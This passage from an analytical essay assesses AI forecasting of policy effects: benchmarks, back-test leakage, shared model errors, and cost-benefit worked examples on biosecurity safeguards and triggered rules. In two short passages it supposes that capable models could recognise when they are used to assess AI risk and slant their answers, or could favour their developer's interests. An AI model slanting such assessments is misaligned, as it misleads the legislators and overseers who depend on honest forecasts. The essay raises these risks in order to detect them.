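The most informative test so far uses randomised experiments, as the earlier tests of human forecasters did. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and had the models forecast the size of each effect. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt compared their forecasts with results that became public after their training data ended. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

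She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 would be 1.5 points. These are the average squared errors for the 21 papers released from May 2026:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

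GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had roughly half the error of predicting no effect every time. They were somewhat too spread out, and when the model forecast a difference of 0.10 between two effects, the real difference was about 0.086 on average. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty were fairly reliable. The models were more accurate when the study plan was longer, which is a good reason to give a model the full text of a bill.

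These results are much better than a sceptic might have expected, but the baselines are easy to beat, and nearly all the studies were randomised trials of a kind that economists have run many times. The only two non-randomised papers among the 39 Vivalt started with examined policies more like an AI law: bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

*HouseholdBench* (2026) tested how well AI models predict households' responses to policy changes. The leading models beat a baseline that assumed no change, but they did not beat XGBoost, a standard statistical method, trained separately for each task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came close without any such training. On tasks that asked for households' own probability estimates, no model beat the no-change baseline, because the models overestimated how much people would revise their beliefs. An organiser forecasting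 how companies will respond to auditors should at least compare the model's answers with a forecast that the companies will carry on as before.

Researchers can also estimate what would have happened if a past policy had not been introduced. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) did this for five policy events affecting Weibo Annotations, a Chinese fact-checking service. The researchers fitted a statistical model to activity before each event, used it to project later activity, and classed the outcome as an increase or decrease if actual activity differed from the projection by more than 20%. Forecasts can be scored against these outcomes, although the outcomes themselves depend on an estimate. The method needs frequent data from before and after the policy, so it could work for reported AI incidents but not for disasters.

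Simulated worlds let researchers observe the effect of an intervention instead of estimating it. *CivWorldBench* (2026) uses Freeciv, the strategy game in which Lee and colleagues tested interventions. It compares runs with an intervention against control and placebo runs, and repeats them to measure how much results vary by chance. The models that ranked highest at ordinary forecasting did not consistently rank highest at predicting the effects of interventions. If the same is true outside the game, an organiser can't rely on ForecastBench rankings to choose a model for policy questions.

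### Simulated experts

Some researchers already use language models in place of experts to estimate risks from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks a danger such as an AI-assisted cyberattack into parts: how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, estimate how much an AI system with a given test score would change each part. A computer then combines the estimates thousands of times to get a range for the yearly damage.

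Such a model represents a policy as a change to one of its parts. Suppose criminals attempt a three-step attack 100 times a year, and the steps have success rates of 40%, 25% and 10%. That gives one successful attack a year. A law that lowers the second rate to 15% would reduce the total to 0.6 a year.

As with market prices, an error that inflates both totals in the same proportion leaves the 40% cut unchanged. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that models with different damage estimates may still identify the same measure as most effective. But simulated experts may well be too optimistic about a law they have just read, which would exaggerate the cut.

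Models' estimates are usually compared with those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues say that in some recent work simulated experts' estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. Quarks and colleagues found that models' estimates of cybersecurity risks were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that these estimates are accurate. Human experts disagree widely on these subjects, so matching them is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

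Ten simulated experts may give ten different forecasts, but these are not independent opinions, because they all come from the same training data. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, points out that telling a model to be a senior or junior economist changes the text it is likely to generate but does not create an economist.

### When the answer leaks into the test

In a back-test, a model forecasts something that has already happened. Suppose an organiser asks a current model to estimate, as of August 2024, the chance that Governor Newsom would sign SB 1047. The model's training data include his veto. An older model trained before the veto might still find an article about it when searching the web. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that both kinds of leak inflated early claims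 about AI forecasters.

Even a modest leak of answers can make a model's back-test score look much better. If a model with a true Brier score of 0.101 already has the answers to a fifth of the questions and scores close to zero on those, its average improves to 0.081, the superforecasters' score in 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews Metaculus's analyses, does not accept back-tests as conclusive evidence that AI systems have matched superforecasters.

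Leaks are harder to spot in a back-test of policy effects. An organiser could give a model the questions about COVID-19 policies that the two teams of forecasters answered in August 2020. The model might appear to do better than the teams did because its training data include later studies of stay-at-home orders.

Vivalt dealt with this by using only results released after each model's training data ended, excluding papers whose findings had appeared earlier, and asking the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the papers she kept, but some from papers she had excluded. Alur and colleagues also ran their system on live markets, where nobody yet knew the answers. Eliseev and Seleznev's *Fake Date Tests* proposes changing the date in the instructions to detect whether a model is using knowledge of the future.

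### Errors that many models share

Averaging a thousand runs of a model removes nearly all the random variation between them but leaves any error they share. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of four points, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of a ten-forecast average has a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. With a thousand forecasts, it is about 2.8.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes, and *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes a mistake they share. The researchers showed models the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of future case numbers. Public-health measures that the models weren't told about then brought the epidemics under control. The more capable models did worse because they detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their range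 to follow it. When growth was linear before the trend broke, the more capable models did better.

The pattern also appeared in real data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazilian inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

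This error could matter for AI policy because an effective law may break a trend. If a model's forecast with the law in place still extends the growth in AI incidents too far, it will understate the law's benefit. Ordinary test scores might not reveal the error. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts in the strategy game as yes-or-no questions, the more capable models looked better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, though the Institute plans to add forecasts of ranges.

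Human and machine forecasters can also share an error. Astral Codex Ten reports that both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, citing a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. A human panel therefore wouldn't necessarily correct a model's forecasts of AI progress.

### Opinions and interests in the training data

A model may also repeat what people have written about a policy. Supporters and opponents publish far more about a controversial bill than researchers do. Jackson and colleagues warn that training data can introduce bias and may be open to manipulation. A company could try to influence forecasts by publishing many versions of the same argument.

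One way to check is to remove the bill's name, sponsors and history from the prompt and ask again. Suppose a model forecasts that the named bill would lower the risk from 18% to 12%, but that an anonymous bill with the same provisions would lower it only to 17%. Five of the six percentage points then depend on what the model associates with that bill. Some of this may be real knowledge, such as which agency would enforce it, so the organiser should restore the facts one at a time to see which ones change the forecast.

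The audit law would bind the companies that make the best AI forecasters. A developer may, deliberately or not, train its model to be more sceptical of rules that would cost the developer money. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable systems could recognise when people are using them to assess AI risk and slant their answers.

An organiser could look for this by asking two companies' models about a rule that binds only one of the companies. These invented figures show how much each model expects the rule to reduce the risk:

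| | Rule binds company A | Rule binds company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A's model | 2 points | 5 points |
| Company B's model | 5 points | 2 points |

Each model forecasts a smaller benefit from a rule that binds its own developer. If the law bound both companies, both models might estimate the benefit at two points, and their agreement would make the estimate look reliable. To detect this shared bias, the organiser needs forecasters with no stake in the law. A human panel can't answer all 500 questions each month, but it could answer 25 chosen at random, and the organiser could compare its answers with the models'.

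## Turning the forecasts into a choice

A legislator with 500 forecasts still has to decide how to vote, which also depends on how bad each outcome would be, what each policy costs and how much she trusts the forecasts. The simplest case has one harm and one set of measures against it, such as safeguards against a man-made epidemic.

### From a probability to a limit on cost

In the Forecasting Research Institute's biological-risk study, safeguards lowered the median expert's forecast of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% a year, assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would prevent

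(1.25% − 0.4%) × 100,000 = 850

expected deaths a year. This is an average over possible futures. In nearly every year there would be no epidemic with or without safeguards, and in a rare year there would be an enormous one.

The true figure is higher, because 100,000 deaths was the minimum for an epidemic to count. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests how much higher. He considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and a study of operational risk also gives worrying results. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which he equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage ($12 million per death). If the extra half a percentage point accounts for those deaths, the average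 epidemic kills two million people. Righetti stresses how uncertain all this is. His estimate also isn't independent of the Institute's, because he worked on that study too.

The 850 deaths apply only to futures in which AI has the capability. If there is a 15% chance of that (an invented figure), the safeguards prevent about 128 expected deaths a year, worth $1.53 billion at $12 million each. This assumes the safeguards achieve nothing in the other 85% of futures, which is too pessimistic. The experts also considered a world in which AI had helped only 10% of non-experts to make influenza, and they expected the safeguards to bring the risk back close to its usual level there too.

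Confounding could make the estimate too optimistic. Governments that agree to screen DNA orders may also be good at catching terrorists and containing outbreaks, and some experts may have credited the safeguards with the whole reduction in risk. Nobody knows how large this error is. A simple test is to halve the estimated effect and see whether the choice changes.

Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, including what people lose because they can't download the most capable models. (This figure is invented too, and the second part would be hard to estimate.)

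| Chance that AI has the capability | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value | Value if the effect is half as large | Worth $1 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 43 | $0.51 billion | $0.26 billion | No |
| 15% | 128 | $1.53 billion | $0.77 billion | Only at the full effect |
| 50% | 425 | $5.1 billion | $2.55 billion | Yes |

The choice changes at a chance of 9.8% if the full effect is real, and at 19.6% if half of it is due to confounding. Confounding on this scale therefore matters only if the chance is between about 10% and 20%, so a legislator doesn't need a precise forecast of AI's progress.

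The assumed size of an epidemic matters far more. If an epidemic would kill two million people instead of 100,000, the safeguards are worth $1 billion when the chance of the capability is above 0.5%, or above 1% if the effect is half as large. Someone who shares the doubts of Parry and colleagues' panel that AI will soon give novices much help in the laboratory might therefore reject the safeguards if they assume 100,000 deaths per epidemic but adopt them if they assume two million. An organiser should ask a panel for the average death toll as well as the chance of passing a threshold.

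### Harms that pull in opposite directions

A law can reduce one danger and increase another. Licensing might keep dangerous models away from criminals. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that badly designed regulation can favour large established companies, obstruct open-source development and so concentrate power among a few laboratories. (The work is a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked.)

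Suppose a panel gives these invented forecasts for the end of 2031:

| | Catastrophe from misuse | A few companies gain lasting control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new law | 10% | 10% |
| Audit law | 8% | 11% |
| Licensing law | 5% | 16% |

To choose, a legislator has to set a weight, *w*, for how bad lasting control by a few companies would be compared with a catastrophe from misuse. The legislator then picks the option with the lowest total when the first column is added to *w* times the second.

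| Weight on control by a few companies | No new law | Audit law | Licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15 | 13.5 | **13** |
| 1 | 20 | **19** | 21 |
| 3 | **40** | 41 | 53 |

Licensing is best if *w* is below 0.6, the audit law if it is between 0.6 and 2, and no new law if it is above 2. Two legislators who agree on every forecast can therefore vote differently if they choose different values of *w*, and a better forecasting panel wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

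The same is true of the epidemic. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths were spread evenly, only 34 of the 850 would be in the US. A member of Congress who counts only US deaths would value the safeguards at about $0.4 billion a year and reject them if they cost $1 billion, even if AI were certain to have the capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts are only one input to a decision, alongside values, constraints and attitudes to risk.

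Forecasters shouldn't set the weights. A good record of predicting elections and oil prices is no evidence that someone knows how to compare a massacre with the loss of political freedom. Nobody can score a weight of 0.6, because no later event will show whether it was right. Voters also can't remove a forecaster whose values they dislike.

Forecasters' values may also influence their probabilities. Suppose a panellist who fears concentrated power raises the forecast of misuse under licensing from 5% to 7% to discourage people from choosing licensing. Licensing is then better than the audit law only if *w* is below 0.2. A legislator who applies her own weight to the altered table counts the concern about power twice. The organiser can make this less likely by telling panellists that someone else will weigh the outcomes.

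The legislator can use the thresholds to decide which forecast needs more work. If her weight is 1, she should ask the panel to look again at the 16% forecast, because licensing would become the best option if that figure were 13%.

### When experts disagree by more than the options differ

Disagreement between experts doesn't always change which option is best. If one expert expects an inexpensive law to cut the risk from 30% to 20% and another expects it to cut the risk from 6% to 4%, both may recommend it. The organiser should work out which option is best according to each expert's forecasts before worrying about how much the forecasts differ.

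In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of forecasts put the chance of an epidemic in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%. Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and safeguards would remove two thirds of the risk. The safeguards would then prevent about three expected deaths a year on the lower forecast, a benefit worth $40 million, and about 667 on the higher one, a benefit worth $8 billion. If they cost $1 billion a year, they would be worth adopting only on the higher forecast.

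The organiser can ask both forecasters what evidence would bring their forecasts closer together. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, because evidence mainly settles disagreements about facts. For example, biologists disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Active Site's trial tested this. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' panel lowered its forecasts of novices' ability to produce a virus much more than its forecasts of an epidemic. Much of the disagreement about epidemics is therefore probably about other things, such as how many people would try to cause one. A study of would-be attackers may do more to settle it than another laboratory trial.

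The government would also have to decide whether to wait for such a study. The value-of-information measure used for panels depends on how far an answer would move a forecast, but this decision depends on whether the answer would change the vote. Suppose the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. Adopting the safeguards now is worth $4.02 billion a year on average, or $3.02 billion after costs. If a study first showed which forecaster was right, the government would adopt the safeguards only in the half of cases where they are worth $8 billion, for an average net benefit of $3.5 billion a year.

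So the study is worth $0.48 billion a year, much more than it is likely to cost. But waiting a year for it means giving up $3.02 billion, which would take more than six years to recover. The government should adopt the safeguards now, pay for the study and set a date to reconsider. If the safeguards instead cost $5 billion a year, it should wait for the study, because adopting them now would lose about $1 billion a year on average.

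Introducing screening in stages can produce some of the evidence. The government could choose at random which DNA companies must start screening a year before the rest, then send harmless but suspicious-looking test orders to both groups. If the screening companies refused 45 of 50 orders and the others refused 20 of 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting epidemics instead would take too long, since at a risk of 1.25% a year the average wait for the first is 80 years.

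This pilot would measure only one step between the law and an epidemic. A real attacker could also buy from sellers outside the early group, so the country would get little protection until the law covered nearly every seller. For the pilot to inform the vote, panellists should state beforehand how each possible refusal rate would change their forecasts of an epidemic.

### Rules that wait for a sign

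The government would start paying for the safeguards as soon as it adopted them, but much of their benefit would come only once AI could help amateurs make viruses. A legislature could instead pass a rule that takes effect when a specified warning sign appears.

AI developers have already adopted voluntary rules of this kind, called if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, it adds security measures, deployment limits and real-time monitoring. Until the condition is met, such a commitment needn't slow AI development, and the only work it requires is designing and running the tests, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

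Suppose the tests cost $50 million a year, the safeguards again cost $1 billion, and the sign appears in time with probability *d* if the capability arrives. With a 15% chance of the capability and the full effect, adopting the safeguards now has a net value of $0.53 billion a year. In billions of dollars, the triggered rule is worth

0.15 × *d* × (10.2 − 1) − 0.05,

which is more than $0.53 billion if *d* is above 42%. With a 50% chance of the capability, *d* would have to be above 90%. With a 5% chance, adopting the safeguards now would lose money, but the triggered rule would be worth having if *d* were above 11%.

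*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says that if-then commitments settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. But the figures show that choosing between such a commitment and immediate action still requires forecasts of how likely the capability is and whether the tests will reveal it in time.

The sign may well come late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that clear evidence of danger may arrive only after action has become more expensive or less effective. If DNA companies need a year to set up screening, the sign must appear at least a year before the danger. Once people have downloaded an open model, the government can't recall every copy, so it would have to act before the release.

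Choosing the sign is also difficult. A rule tied to the written virology test would have taken effect by April 2025, but one tied to novices' success in Active Site's laboratory trial wouldn't have taken effect that summer. The law must also cover unclear results. In 2025 several developers said that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing the models had crossed a threshold. If safeguards are compulsory unless the developer can rule out the capability, they will start earlier but more often be unnecessary. A developer that runs its own tests also has a reason to overlook the sign. This is one reason for states to verify and enforce these commitments, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes.

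Sarma and colleagues recommend using signs to trigger a reassessment. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of automatic responses because AI has already passed milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. But no law required anyone to act on those milestones, so this history could equally support automatic rules. Their better argument is that the right response depends on circumstances that legislators can't foresee. One compromise would be to have the safeguards take effect 60 days after the sign appears unless Congress votes to stop them.

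### What other methods supply

The epidemic calculation is a small cost-benefit analysis. An analyst converts lives and money into a common unit, compares the total with the cost and finds the values at which the answer changes. For a policy such as a speed limit, analysts can estimate the effect from past accidents. No such record exists for safeguards on AI models, so the estimated reduction of 0.85 percentage points has to come from a forecast or a model, and any error in that estimate carries through to the final figure.

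*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that cost-benefit analysis can support precaution rather than waiting when AI is closely connected to other systems and one failure can spread to many. Leaving out those knock-on effects would be the same kind of mistake as assuming that every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people.

In a scenario exercise, officials work through an imagined crisis. They might discover that a buyer could split a suspicious DNA order among five companies, or that no agency has the authority to stop an order on a weekend. Forecasters would probably miss both problems, because they answer questions about options someone else has written. But the exercise doesn't produce a probability, so it can't show whether a shared database of orders is worth the money.

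Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts mainly to structure scenarios. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach suits preparations that are cheap or useful in many crises, but it helps less in choosing between two expensive laws. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* also criticises planning that begins by ranking threats by likelihood and impact. It describes how Britain now adds a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the whole government could respond. The paper also finds that nobody has systematically matched a wide range of AI scenarios with the capabilities governments would need.

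The most natural way to combine the methods is to run the scenario exercise first, to improve the list of options. A panel can then forecast the effect of each option, and a cost-benefit analysis can compare those effects with the costs.

### Whether anyone has used the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. They therefore recommend conditional questions, and expect that senior officials will have to insist on them. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, describes a possible procedure in which officials propose, say, three interventions and forecasters estimate each one's chance of success, with a forecast for the status quo as a baseline.

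There seems to be no public case of a government or AI company changing a decision about AI because of a conditional forecast. In the closest documented case, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for better tests of AI, partly because of a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risk, which it cited in its public announcement. The forecasters had expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests had little bearing on their disagreements about AI's impact. But those forecasts were about which evidence would be informative, not what a policy would achieve.

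Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive, says its work has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and it has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a conditional forecast changed anyone's mind, or whether the change was for the better. Rosenberg thinks conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but admits that fitting them to decision-makers' needs is still a big challenge.

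Some experienced people are more critical. In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold calls the field a solution in search of a problem. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former British Treasury adviser who led the department's economic response to the war in Ukraine, argues that forecasters pay too little attention to how the world works. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and two days to recommend something. A panel that takes six weeks to answer a carefully worded question will miss that deadline, and it can't easily use the official's secret documents. Rosenberg expects AI forecasters to help with both problems.

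Some decisions also suit the method better than others. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* offers AI forecasts of a decision's effects when four conditions hold: one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Under those conditions, the choice reveals little that the forecaster didn't already know, which removes much of the confounding. The company says it has tested the method, but it is describing its own product. A foundation officer choosing among grants could come close to meeting all four conditions. Congress, with 535 voting members and months of bargaining over a bill, would fail at least the first and probably the third. The first well-documented uses therefore seem more likely to come from funders than from legislatures.
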